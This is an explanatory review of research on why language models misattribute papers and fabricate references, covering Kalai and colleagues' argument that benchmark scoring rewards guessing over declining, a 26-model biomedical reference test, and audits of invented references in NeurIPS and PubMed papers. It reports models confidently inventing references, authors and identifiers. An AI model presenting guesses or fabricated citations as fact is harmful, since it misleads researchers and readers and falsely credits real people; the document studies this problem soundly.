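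R also rises with the logarithm of L, the total length of the shared and distinctive words divided by the length of the distinctive words. In "A famous singer in North Korea is", only "singer" is distinctive, so L = (6 + 1)/1 = 7. Zhang and colleagues tested this on GPT-4o with Schrödinger's cat, a thought experiment in which a cat in a sealed box has an even chance of being alive. When they stated briefly that the cat was dead before it went into the box, the model correctly answered that it had no chance of being alive. When they surrounded the word "dead" with a longer description of the experiment, the model answered 50%.

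The popularity of the phrase "scaling laws" is the more likely cause of the Kaplan error. The length of the title probably does not explain it, because most words in the title set the paper apart from Kaplan's.

Zhang and colleagues fitted the formula to models trained on artificial data, then used it to predict error rates for existing models that they had trained further on invented facts. The predictions were off by 8.0% of the true rate on average, or four percentage points if the true rate was 50%. In both cases, however, they controlled how often each fact appeared. They could not examine the training data of GPT-4o or DeepSeek, and they acknowledge that nobody can yet measure precisely how common a piece of knowledge is in ordinary text. They therefore have a good explanation for the one wrong answer about authorship, but no measurement to support it.

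They also tried to correct the errors without retraining. They give the model the same question twice, once in full and once with a distinctive part hidden, and favour answers that become more likely when the hidden part is restored. Suppose, with invented figures, that the model gives Kaplan a probability of 0.5 and Tay 0.3 for the full title, and Kaplan 0.6 and Tay 0.02 with the distinctive words hidden. Without the method, the model would answer Kaplan. But restoring the hidden words makes Kaplan slightly less likely (0.5/0.6 ≈ 0.83) and Tay 15 times more likely (0.3/0.02), so the method picks Tay.

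On the group's own test of overshadowed facts, this raised the share of correct answers from 20.8% to 46.8% for Llama-2-7b-chat and from 21.6% to 49.5% for Mistral-7b. Both models still got more than half the answers wrong.

### Why a guess scores better than a blank

Training can teach a model to decline more often than models now do. Kalai and colleagues blame the tests that developers use to compare models. Most score "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer, so guessing can raise a model's score but not lower it. Nine of the ten popular tests they reviewed graded answers this way. The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale, but under its instructions, "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair answer that contains invented facts.

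The pressure to guess begins in pretraining. Kalai and colleagues show that producing true statements is at least as hard as recognising them. If someone sorts a set of half true statements and half random plausible falsehoods by the probability the model gives each one, and 10% of the set ends up in the wrong half, then at least about 20% of what the model generates will be false. The result requires plausible falsehoods to far outnumber truths and the model's probabilities to match the training text reasonably well overall. Both conditions seem likely to hold for paper titles, since each researcher wrote only a tiny fraction of the papers in their field.

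Their remedy is to penalise wrong answers and to state the penalty in the question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is the confidence that the test requires. If the model's answer has a probability p of being right, its average score is

p × 1 − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero when p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. So answering is worthwhile only if the chance of being right is above t.

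Suppose a model has a 60% chance of being right about a paper's author and t is 0.75. The penalty for a wrong answer is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. If the model answers, its average score is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6. Declining scores 0, so it should decline. With no penalty, the same guess would score 0.6 on average.

| Required confidence (t) | Cost of a wrong answer | Average score for answering at 60% confidence | Better choice |
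| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | Answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | Decline |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | Decline |

(The 2025 preprint gives the penalty for t = 0.75 as 2, which does not match its own formula. The journal version has 3.)

Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea, and some school exams use them. The newer part of the proposal is telling the model the penalty. A model cannot adjust to a penalty it hasn't been told about, and the right penalty depends on the situation, since a wrong guess about an acronym matters less than one about how many people a lift can carry.

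### Four models told the cost of an error

In the journal version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) add an experiment on newer models. They gave Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 the 4,326 short factual questions in the SimpleQA test. They also tried a simple safeguard in which the model answers twice and then judges whether its answers agree. If they agree, it gives the first one, and if not, it declines to answer.

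When the questions did not mention scoring, the safeguard reduced errors in all four models but also reduced the number of right answers. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. When the questions stated the scoring, the safeguard improved the score of every model at every penalty. (This includes a penalty of zero, but there the safeguard was different. The instructions told the model never to decline, so it picked the better of its two answers.)

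The models declined more often when the stated penalty for errors was higher, but not nearly often enough. Without the safeguard, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so a model that declined every question would have beaten them. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that fewer than 75% of the answers a model gave were right, although answering was worthwhile only when the chance of being right was above 75%.

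An older comparison in the same paper shows that ordinary scoring hides how often a model answers wrongly. More than three-quarters of the answers from OpenAI's o4-mini on SimpleQA were wrong, yet its accuracy was slightly higher than GPT-5-mini's. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer.

The blog Live in the Future reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis found "hallucination rates" for three later models of 86% (GPT-5.5), 50% (Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview) and 36% (Claude Opus 4.7). The rate is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model failed to get right, so it reflects how often the model guesses instead of declining. These figures are second-hand, but if they are accurate, developers facing similar tests have made quite different choices about guessing.

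### Where the incentive argument falls short

In the Karpathy case, the model guessed for one researcher and declined for the other. Name recognition explains this difference better than incentives, which cannot explain it alone because the reward for guessing was the same for both. Incentives may explain why developers have not trained models to decline more reliably, but that claim is about the industry and is harder to test.

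The evidence for that claim is still thin. In a talk presenting the 2025 work of Kalai and colleagues, Santosh Vempala called it "entirely theoretical". The 2026 experiment shows that a stated penalty can make a safeguard look worthwhile, but it tested models that had already been trained, so it does not show that training against such tests would produce models that guess less, or that the current tests caused the guessing.

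The theory also simplifies what counts as an error. *Innovation* (2026) points out that the original version, by Kalai and Vempala, does not define truth separately from the training text. Under that definition, a model trained only on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it makes a statement that isn't in Wikipedia, even if the statement correctly says who wrote a paper. The 2025 version lets errors be defined as plausible falsehoods instead, but it still treats all wrong answers as equally wrong, so a long biography with one false date counts the same as an entirely invented one.

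Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination is avoidable because a model can always abstain, though some researchers have argued otherwise. A program could avoid errors by answering a fixed list of questions from a database and replying "I don't know" to everything else, but it would not be very useful. A search tool lets the model answer more questions, but if the search fails, ordinary scoring still rewards a guess.

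A more serious difficulty for misattributed papers is that penalties help only if the model is less confident when it is wrong. This is often the case with arbitrary facts. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. Comparing the answers would have caught this. But a strong association can produce the same wrong name every time. When Zhang and colleagues had Llama-2-7b-chat choose the most consistent of several answers on their test of overshadowed facts, its accuracy fell from 20.8% to 16.4%.

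## Twenty-six models asked for biomedical references

A full reference links a title to its authors, a journal, a year and an identifier. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked models for references to medical papers and checked these links separately. More than half of the responses named a paper that does not seem to exist, and only about one in seven was right in every field checked.

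### A passage with a gap

The researchers took 69 passages from published papers in ten areas, such as cardiology, oncology and public health, and replaced one reference in each with a placeholder. The missing reference was real in 19 passages, and in the other 50 it was a fabricated one that the team had found in an earlier audit of published papers. They wanted to test whether the same text would lead a model to invent a reference again.

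Each model received the whole passage and a request for the complete missing reference, including title, authors, journal, year and either a PubMed number or a DOI. None of the models could search the web, so the study tested recall. The models came from eight developers and dated from March 2023 to May 2026. The study used two wordings of the request and repeated runs, and collected 24,518 usable responses.

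A program looked for each title in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar, and scored its similarity to the titles it found:

similarity = 2 × (matching characters) / (total characters in both titles)

A real paper counted as a candidate match if it scored at least 0.90, and a person then checked that it was not a different paper with a similar title. Each response fell into one of four groups.

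| Outcome | Meaning | Share of responses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Verifiable | The title matches a real paper, and at least one identifier leads to it | 30.9% |
| Partial match | The title matches a real paper, but no identifier given leads to it | 12.0% |
| Fabricated | The title matches no paper in the four indexes | 55.4% |
| Declined | The model refused to supply a reference | 1.7% |

A reference could count as "verifiable" even if the paper was not the one missing from the passage and did not support the passage, so a model could have passed by naming the same famous paper 69 times. The reference could also give the wrong authors, journal and year. When Topaz and colleagues required those details to match too, only 14.9% of all responses passed.

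In response to the passages, the models invented new references and rarely repeated the fabricated ones that had appeared in print. The titles they produced had an average similarity of 0.34 to those of the published fabrications.

### The best and worst models

Claude Opus 4.6, from Anthropic, got every field right in 54.6% of its responses, the highest share of any model. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 followed at 48.1%. With only 69 passages, that difference could easily be due to chance. Ministral 3B, a small model from Mistral, was clearly the worst, with 98.4% of its responses fabricated and none verifiable. Eleven of the 26 models got every field right in less than a tenth of their responses.

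| Model | Verifiable | Partial match | Fabricated | Declined | Authors right, among verifiable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.6% | 3.5% | 18.5% | 0.3% | 78.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.6% | 7.8% | 13.0% | 2.6% | 28.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.8% | 9.4% | 14.5% | 0.2% | 68.4% |
| Grok 4.3 | 49.0% | 10.6% | 40.2% | 0.2% | 63.5% |
| GPT-4o | 47.1% | 17.0% | 35.9% | 0.0% | 29.8% |
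| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.8% | 2.9% | 10.2% | 52.1% | 73.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.6% | 14.8% | 50.6% | 0.0% | 55.6% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 24.2% | 14.4% | 61.2% | 0.1% | 53.9% |
| Ministral 3B | 0.0% | 1.6% | 98.4% | 0.0% | – |

Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate, but it declined more than half of the requests. Of the references it gave, 21.3% were fabricated, slightly more than for Opus 4.6. If a model declines when it is least likely to be right, its remaining answers should be better than usual. There is little sign of that here, although the two models may not recall the same papers. The only other model that declined often was Claude Haiku 4.5, which declined 14.9% of requests.

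Whether this caution is worthwhile depends on how much harm a bad reference does. Suppose, as in the scoring scheme of Kalai and colleagues, that a verifiable reference earns 1 point, declining earns 0, and a partial match or a fabricated reference loses c points. Over 100 requests, Opus 4.6 would score 77.6 − 22.0c and Opus 4.8 would score 34.8 − 13.1c. The scores are equal when c is about 4.8, so the more cautious model is the better choice only if the harm from a bad reference is at least about five times the benefit of a good one, as it may well be in a medical review.

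Size mattered more clearly than whether a model's weights were public. When a developer had models of different sizes in the test, the smallest gave the fewest verifiable references. For example, the rate was 2.2% for Meta's Llama 4 Scout and 36.5% for the larger Llama 4 Maverick. DeepSeek-R1, whose weights are public, fabricated references less often than ten of the 15 proprietary models.

### Three years of asking chatbots for references

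The first tests of this kind came soon after ChatGPT's release. For *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, Walters and Wilder (2023) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write short literature reviews on 42 topics. The reviews contained 636 references. GPT-3.5 fabricated 55% of its references, and GPT-4 fabricated 18%. *Hallucination Detector* (Neralla, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that Athaluri and colleagues, also in 2023, found that many of the DOIs a chatbot supplied did not resolve. Chelli and colleagues (2024) compared ChatGPT with Google's Bard on references for systematic reviews. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) cites that study as finding only 16–20% of DOIs correct. Since then, the best models have improved, but not steadily. In the 26-model study, the share of fabricated references from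 OpenAI's main models fell from 61.2% with GPT-3.5 Turbo to 35.9% with GPT-4o in May 2024, stayed near that level through GPT-5.2 in December 2025, and fell to 14.5% with GPT-5.5 in April 2026. Newer models were also trained on later text, which may account for part of the gain.

The tasks differ, so GPT-4's 18% in 2023 can't be compared directly with the 2026 results, although it is as good as some of the best of them. A model writing a literature review can favour papers it recalls well, while a model filling a gap in a passage has less choice about what to cite.

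### The right paper with the wrong authors

When a model did name a real paper, the authors were the field it most often got wrong.

| Field | Wrong in verifiable references | Wrong in partial matches |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Authors | 48.3% | Not reported |
| Year | 4.2% | 35.0% |
| Journal | 2.9% | 32.3% |

The usual pattern was a correct first author followed by invented co-authors, probably because other papers often cite a work by its first author and "et al.", while the full list appears in fewer places. A wrong identifier also tended to come with other mistakes, since partial matches had the wrong year or journal far more often.

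A model's author list counted as correct if its names matched the start of the real list, in order, even if it left out later names. For a hypothetical paper by Quennell, Adeyemi and Lindqvist, "Quennell et al." would count as right and "Quennell, Marsh and Okafor" as wrong. A model that listed fewer names therefore had fewer chances to get one wrong, and Topaz and colleagues do not report how many names each model gave.

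That may explain part of the difference between Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They gave almost the same share of verifiable references, so anyone who checked only that the papers existed would have rated them about equally. But Opus named the authors correctly in 78.7% of those references, and Sonnet in 28.7%. Every field was correct in 54.6% of Opus's responses and 19.9% of Sonnet's.

The author scores are harder to compare between models that found different numbers of papers. GPT-3.5 Turbo had a higher author score than Sonnet 4.5 despite being more than two years older. But it gave less than a third as many verifiable references per request, and those papers were probably better known.

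### Identifiers that open another paper

Among the responses that named a real paper, 28% gave no identifier that led to it. Topaz and colleagues describe two of these failures, though they print no complete reference from a model. One model gave the exact title of a published study on fat tissue and heart disease but the PubMed number of a paper on orthodontics. Another gave the correct title of an immunotherapy paper but an identifier for a paper on economics.

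Such mismatches follow from how identifiers work. PubMed numbers are serial numbers of up to eight digits, and most of those issued belong to an article. A plausible number invented by a model is therefore likely to match a real paper on an unrelated subject. A DOI begins with a code for the organisation that registered it. The publisher chooses the rest, which often ends in a serial number. A model can learn the code and the pattern from other DOIs by the same publisher, but the final digits are arbitrary. If it gets those wrong, the DOI will lead either to another article or to nothing.

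Two smaller studies counted how many fabricated or incorrect DOIs led to the wrong record and how many did not work. Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, had GPT-4o write six literature reviews on mental disorders. Of the 33 DOIs attached to fabricated references, 21 led to real but unrelated articles and 12 did not work. In *Structural Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026), a model had to fill in the details of 50 publications. It supplied only 12 DOIs, of which eight did not resolve and four led to other records.

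A link that opens a real article is therefore weak evidence that the reference is correct. The reader has to compare the title on the page with the title in the reference.

### Different questions, different rates

Linardon and colleagues got quite different results from GPT-4o, one of the models in the larger study. GPT-4o fabricated only 19.9% of its 176 references, compared with 35.9% for the biomedical passages. Among the real references, the DOI was the least reliable field and the author list was one of the most reliable, with errors in 14.9%. Fabrication varied by topic, from 6% for major depression to 29% for body dysmorphic disorder, which has a much smaller literature. They state in their abstract that nearly two-thirds of all the references were fabricated or inaccurate, but their own counts give 99 of 176, or 56%. The higher figure seems to come from treating the 77 accurate references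 as the faulty ones.

Even the ranking of the models can change from study to study. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026) asked ten models for papers in four fields. *GhostCite* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) asked 13 models for papers in 40 areas of computer science and checked only the titles. The table shows the share of bad references for five models that appear in more than one study. Naser's strict figure counts any reference with a match score below 80 out of 100 as hallucinated, and his loose figure uses a cutoff of 65.

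| Model | Topaz and colleagues | Naser, strict | Naser, loose | *GhostCite* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 32.7% | 56.8% | 22.8% | – |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 43.9% | 28.9% | 14.0% | 14.2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 48.1% | 33.5% | 11.8% | 45.8% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 81.4% | 49.4% | 18.0% | – |
| GPT-4o-mini | 83.4% | 45.3% | 16.7% | – |

Claude Haiku 4.5 has the lowest rate of the five for the biomedical passages and the highest on both of Naser's measures. DeepSeek-V3.1 was the best of all 13 models on computer science but middling on medicine.

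Naser's totals need careful reading, because he classifies 58.3% of the references that fail his strict test as probably real papers. The totals also seem to include a task in which models only picked papers from a supplied list. When he asked for references from memory, 55.0% failed for "seminal" papers and 74.1% for recent ones, but the overall failure rate was only 41.7%, so easier answers must have pulled it down. He bases his conclusion that hallucinated references are "prompt-induced" on 3,030 answers to questions that did not ask for references. The models gave no hallucinated references in those answers, but the instructions told them not to cite anything.

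Invented references rarely recur. When only one model named a work, Naser could match it to a real one 16.5% of the time, compared with 95.6% when three or more models named it. When a single model received the same request three times, references that appeared in at least two runs matched real works 88.9% of the time, compared with 28.6% for those that appeared once.

The biomedical study's results may not hold in other fields. In Naser's data, 39.4% of biomedical references failed, compared with 50.1% in structural engineering and 26.6% in language processing and AI. Differences within a discipline can be larger. In *GhostCite*, the average rate was 28.8% for research on computation and language but 80.2% for digital libraries.

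The 69 passages may also have been unusually hard. Most were published with a fabricated reference, and some may make claims that no real paper supports. Separate results for the 19 passages with real references would have helped to settle this, but Topaz and colleagues do not give them. Their "fabricated" group could also include some real papers with badly garbled titles, which this report would call corrupted references.

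Both versions of their prompt asked for one complete reference, and other requests can give much worse results. Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026), in *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, put 144 questions to four models in five ways, all without search. When they asked for work from a particular period, typically the last five years, the share of GPT-4o's references that their program could confirm fell from 23.5% to 1.9%. Claude Sonnet's fell from 38.1% to 11.9%. Almost all the references had dates in the requested period, so the models followed the instruction while naming works that the program could not confirm. (The confirmed shares are low partly because the program left about half the references unresolved. A manual check of 35 of those found 16 fabricated and four real, with the rest still uncertain.)

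The lack of web search is the biggest difference between this test and how many people now use chatbots. Xu and colleagues found that search had no consistent effect on fabrication in their test. To test whether search produces accurate details, Rao and Callison-Burch gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash the title and first author of 931 papers, let them search, and asked for a reference in a standard format. Because the models already had the title, this mainly tested for corrupted references.

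Only 50.9% of the references were correct in every field that applied. Issue numbers and DOIs were the least accurate fields, at 72.0% and 75.5%. Author accuracy was 90.7% in the main score, which checked only the first author's surname, but fell to 79.6% when every surname had to match. Medicine was the hardest of the four subjects tested. Accuracy across all fields fell from 92.7% for highly cited papers to 65.0% for papers from 2025 and 2026, even though the models searched for more than 97% of the recent ones.

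## Invented references in published papers

NeurIPS, a prestigious AI research conference, accepted about a quarter of the papers submitted to its main track in 2025. At least three reviewers read each one. GPTZero, a Canadian company that sells detection software, ran its reference checker on 4,841 of the 5,290 accepted papers. In *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, Shmatko, Adam and colleagues list 100 references that the company's staff judged to be AI errors. They give the number of affected papers as 51 in one place and 53 in another, about 1% of the papers checked.

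The checker flags any reference that it cannot match online, and a person then reviews it. The company attributes misspellings, dead links and missing page numbers to people, and other errors to AI, such as mixing details from several real references, inventing authors or DOIs, and expanding an initial into the wrong first name. This division is plausible, but the company reports no comparison with papers from before ChatGPT, so its list doesn't show how often people make the second kind of mistake without AI.

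In a smaller study, *The Case of the Mysterious Citations*, Bienz, Pearson and Garcia de Gonzalo (2026) compared the 2021 and 2025 proceedings of four high-performance computing conferences. They looked for references whose titles did not exist at the place cited, ignoring small errors. They found none in 2021 and 38 in 2025, in 13 of 353 papers. They could not prove that AI was responsible. All four conferences required authors to disclose their use of AI, and nobody had disclosed using it to generate references. But one paper contained a link with a tag that ChatGPT adds to web addresses, and its authors had disclosed only help with grammar.

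### What the hundred entries contain

In *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, Ansari (2026) sorted GPTZero's 100 entries into five categories, giving each entry a primary code for its most obvious fault and a secondary code for another.

| Category | Meaning | Primary | Secondary |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total fabrication | Nothing in the reference matches a real work | 66 | 1 |
| Partial corruption | Real and invented details together | 27 | 3 |
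| Identifier hijacking | The identifier leads to a different paper | 4 | 29 |
| Placeholder | Unfinished text, such as an author called "Firstname Lastname" | 2 | 4 |
| Semantic hallucination | A plausible title that belongs to no real work | 1 | 63 |

Ansari gave each of the 100 entries two codes, which guaranteed the result the paper stresses, that every entry had more than one fault. The categories also overlap. Total fabrications should share nothing with any real work, but some carry the identifier of a real paper. Ansari coded the entries alone, so no one else checked the borderline cases, and the 66% is best read as a rough figure.

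Many entries combine pieces of real references. One credits "Deepfm: a factorization-machine based neural network for ctr prediction" to Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba at a 2015 conference. The paper Kingma and Ba published there introduced Adam, a method for training neural networks. DeepFM, a system for predicting which links people will click, comes from a 2017 paper by Huifeng Guo and others. Papers on such systems often cite both, which may be how the two were mixed up.

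Another entry draws on at least three works:

| Part of the entry | Where it comes from |
| --- | --- |
| Itay Hubara, Matthieu Courbariaux, Daniel Soudry, Rami El-Yaniv and Yoshua Bengio | A team that wrote about neural networks using low-precision numbers (El-Yaniv's first name is Ran) |
| "Quantizing deep convolutional networks for efficient inference: A whitepaper" | A 2018 paper by Raghuraman Krishnamoorthi |
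| The arXiv number | A third paper |

Even an almost entirely fabricated entry can stand for a real source. One credits "Mineclip", a nonexistent paper on video annotation, to Mehdi Azabou and two other people. The researchers who cited it told GPTZero that they meant *Mine Your Own View*, a 2021 preprint by Azabou and others. The entry matched the preprint only in its first author and the word "Mine". Ansari calls the entry a total fabrication, which fairly describes its text but not what the researchers intended.

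Ansari also proposes that models learn false references from their training data and repeat them. The one example is an entry on depth estimation, which Ansari traced to the first version of a preprint called *NFL-BA*. However, GPTZero found the entry in a NeurIPS paper with nearly the same title, also called *NFL-BA*. The preprint looks like an earlier version of that paper, so the mistake probably just carried over from the paper's own draft.

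Four papers contained 28 of the 100 erroneous entries, and the rest had one or two each. The paper with the most, 13, was about measuring uncertainty in language models.

### Two audits of millions of papers

Two larger audits appeared in May 2026. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026), Zhao, Wang and colleagues checked references in four archives. (This is a different Zhao from the one whose team put 144 questions to four models.) Topaz and colleagues, who ran the 26-model test, reported the other audit in a letter to *The Lancet*. The fullest account of their method is in *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026), by CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota.

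| | Zhao and colleagues | Topaz and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Papers | 2.5 million in arXiv, bioRxiv, SSRN and PubMed Central | 2.5 million in the open-access part of PubMed Central |
| Period | January 2020 to August 2025 | January 2023 to February 2026 |
| References checked | 111 million | 97.1 million |
| First test | Does a work with this title exist? | Does the identifier lead to the work described? |
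| What they count | The rise in unmatched references since 2022 | Individual references whose titles appear in no database |
| Result | An estimated 146,932 in 2025 | 4,046 in 2,810 papers over the whole period |

Zhao and colleagues first searched for each reference's title in two large indexes, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, and matched 95.1% of references. They used GPT-4o-mini to remove items that were probably not academic works, such as news stories, which cut the unmatched share to 2.33%. Correcting badly extracted titles and searching again reduced it to 1.54%. They then looked up the remaining titles in Google Scholar.

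Some references that fail all these steps are real, for example because no index covers the work. The team therefore does not label any single reference as invented. The share of references without a match was roughly stable until late 2022, so the team treats that level as the normal rate of error and counts only the excess. By August 2025, the excess was 0.21% of references in bioRxiv (biology preprints), 0.27% in PubMed Central (published medical and biological papers), 0.39% in arXiv and 1.91% in SSRN (social science and law). That came to about 12,700 references that month. The data end in August, so the total for 2025 assumes that the trend continued to December.

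Topaz and colleagues used software to fetch the record that each reference's identifier led to and compare it with the details in the reference. The software filtered the mismatches to remove false alarms, then searched for the remaining titles in the same four indexes as in the 26-model test. They counted a reference as fabricated if none of the indexes had its title, and as an ordinary reference error if the title existed but the identifier was wrong.

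Throughout 2023, there were about four fabricated references per 10,000 papers. The rate began to climb in mid-2024, reaching 51.3 by the end of 2025 and 56.9 in the first seven weeks of 2026. The share of papers with at least one fabricated reference rose about tenfold, from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in early 2026. Review articles, which doctors often rely on for summaries of the evidence, had a 57% higher rate than other papers. In the worst case the team describes, a 2025 paper on a narrow topic in urinary surgery, 18 of the 30 references checked were fabricated and credited to real urologists.

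### Why the totals are so far apart

The difference in coverage explains little of the gap between the two audits. Zhao and colleagues covered four archives and Topaz and colleagues covered part of one, but Zhao and colleagues estimate that 8,140 of the 12,700 invented references for August 2025 were in PubMed Central alone. They must have scaled up that figure, because they examined only a tenth of the archive's recent papers. Their one-month estimate for PubMed Central is twice the number of invented references that Topaz and colleagues flagged in roughly the same archive over three years.

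The difference is also large per reference. The papers in the *Lancet* audit had about 39 checked references each, so 51.3 fabrications per 10,000 papers means that about 0.013% of references were fabricated. Zhao and colleagues' estimate for PubMed Central, 0.27%, is about 20 times higher.

Much of this probably comes from the references that Topaz and colleagues left out. They extracted 126 million but checked only 97.1 million. A reader commenting on Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) pointed out that the other 23% had no working identifier, and argued that the most blatant fabrications are probably among them. The reader found over 300 suspicious articles just by searching for reference lists that credited "Doe J" and "Smith J" together. One of these articles had at least nine fabricated references, all with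 DOIs that did not work.

A rough calculation suggests how much the exclusion could matter. If 0.013% of the checked references and 0.27% of all references are invented, then the share among the unchecked ones must be about

(0.27% − 0.77 × 0.013%) / 0.23 ≈ 1.1%.

If about one in 90 of the excluded references were invented, that alone would close the gap. This seems possible because invented references often lack a working identifier, but nobody has checked.

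The teams also handled doubtful cases in opposite ways. Topaz and colleagues flagged only references they were fairly sure were invented, and their filters probably removed some invented ones. In their validation, 91% of flagged references were fabricated, which would leave about 360 false alarms among the 4,046. The estimate by Zhao and colleagues doesn't require judging individual references, but it includes anything else that made references harder to match after 2022. For example, if the indexes had become slower to add new papers, the estimate would count the resulting unmatched references as hallucinated. The team reports that the estimate held up in several sensitivity tests.

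Both audits count a reference as invented only if its title matches no real work. They would not count a reference that credits "Deepfm" to Kingma and Ba, because DeepFM is a real title. Both figures therefore leave out most corrupted references, so the true number of references with false links must be higher.

### Chatbots, honest mistakes or paper mills

Neither method can show who or what invented a particular reference. A paper mill, a business that sells fraudulent or low-quality manuscripts, might invent references with or without a language model. Topaz and colleagues found signs of this in one surgical journal, where the same two people were core authors on 11 papers in 2025. Those papers contained 15 fabricated references on subjects from gene editing to gut bacteria. The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn*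 notes that the team did not rule out paper mills or changes in indexing as causes of the rise.

Zhao and colleagues have better evidence that language models are the main cause. They estimated the use of AI in arXiv papers from the wording of abstracts, and found more unmatched references in the fields and papers that seemed to use it most. The correlation across fields was moderate (0.44). The share of arXiv papers in which up to a tenth of the references were unmatched rose by 3.6 percentage points, but the share in which at least half were unmatched rose by only 0.1 points. This looks more like many authors accepting a few bad suggestions than a few paper mills producing worthless papers. In the *Lancet* audit, too, 91% of the affected papers had only one or two fabricated references.

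The timing is harder to explain, because ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 but both audits put the start of the steepest rise in mid-2024. Topaz and colleagues point to the 100 to 200 days that journals take to publish a paper, but this cannot fully explain the delay, because preprints appear within days and followed much the same pattern. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI search and research assistants, which arrived after ChatGPT, led more people to collect references with AI.

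They also found that hallucinated references were more common among less experienced researchers and small teams. On arXiv, last authors whose papers contained hallucinated references had published 62% fewer papers before 2023 than last authors on comparable papers. By 2025, the two groups were publishing about the same number.

### Who gets the credit

A reference to a non-existent paper can name a real person. One entry in GPTZero's table credits Claudia Goldin, a Nobel laureate in economics, with an article she did not write. Most people named this way probably never find out. Sarah Richardson, a professor, learned of a false reference to her work because the editor of *Disability Studies Quarterly* wrote to her, as Retraction Watch's *Above and beyond* (2026) reports.

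Zhao and colleagues tested whether such credit favours particular people. They took the author names from references in arXiv papers and looked for matching researcher profiles. To avoid confusing people with the same name, they accepted a match only if the citing paper was on a subject close to that researcher's work.

They then had to allow for unmatched references that were merely ordinary errors. They gave each unmatched reference a probability p of being a hallucination and a probability q = 1 − p of being an ordinary error, depending on when the citing paper appeared. Suppose, with invented figures, that 0.6% of references were unmatched before 2023 and 1.0% in some later month. The excess is 0.4 points out of 1.0, so the simplest estimate for that month would be p = 0.4 and q = 0.6. For matched references, both are zero. The team fitted the equation

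y = α + γ + δ + βp + θq + ε

Here y is the quantity of interest, such as the number of papers by the credited researcher. The terms γ and δ adjust for field and date, α is a constant and ε is the remaining variation. The main result is β, the estimated difference in y between hallucinated and real references. Ordinary errors have their own term, θ, so they should not distort β.

Names in hallucinated references were 22.2% less likely to match any profile, so many of them were probably invented too. The researchers whose profiles did match had published 68.8% more papers and received 58.3% more citations than those in comparable real references. They were also 6.4 percentage points more likely to have male names, a relative increase of 7.6%, which implies a rise from about 84% to about 91%. The team calls the evidence on gender only suggestive.

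This fits the finding that models recall the co-authors of highly cited researchers better than those of less cited researchers. However, the matching rule may exaggerate the effect. A researcher with 200 papers is more likely than one with five to have written something close to the citing paper, so false credit to productive researchers is easier to detect. The practical benefit to them is also doubtful, because citing a non-existent paper doesn't raise the citation count of any real one.

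The bias towards prominent researchers may matter more in correct references. Zhao and colleagues found that the valid references in papers with hallucinated references also leaned towards prominent researchers, compared with those in similar papers without hallucinations. If a chatbot suggested many of these valid references, it may be directing real citations to researchers who already have many. But inexperienced authors might cite well-known work more often anyway, and the comparison did not match papers on their authors' experience.

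### What should happen to the papers

When *Fortune* asked the NeurIPS board about GPTZero's findings, the board replied that the content of the affected papers was "not necessarily invalidated" (Goldman, 2026, *NeurIPS, one of the world's top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers*). It gave the example that authors may have given a model a partial description of a real paper and asked it to format the reference. The board added that the conference had told reviewers in 2025 to flag hallucinations. The "Mineclip" case is much like the board's example. But according to Shmatko and colleagues, the conference's policy makes hallucinated references grounds for rejecting a paper or revoking its acceptance.

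Ansari argues that invented references are not harmless errors, because they don't provide evidence for a claim, let readers trace it or credit the right people, as references should. This argument is convincing when a claim depends on the invented reference, but less so when the reference is one of several cited for a point that nobody disputes.

arXiv has taken a harder line. On 14 May 2026, Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its computer science section, announced a one-year ban for authors whose submissions contain "incontrovertible evidence" that they did not check a language model's output. Such evidence includes hallucinated references and leftover comments from the model. FlowingData (2026) quotes his reasoning, which is that if authors did not check the output, "we can't trust anything in the paper". After the year is over, a reputable outlet must accept an author's papers before arXiv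 will host them, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East.

Futurism's *Academics in Meltdown Now That They're Responsible for AI Hallucinations* (2026) collects objections from academics. James Miller, an economist, asked how an author could verify a reference in a language or technical field that only a co-author understands. Luca Ambrogioni, an AI researcher, said that even careful people make copying errors, and that a permanent penalty for one lapse was absurd. He seems to have meant the condition that applies after the first year.

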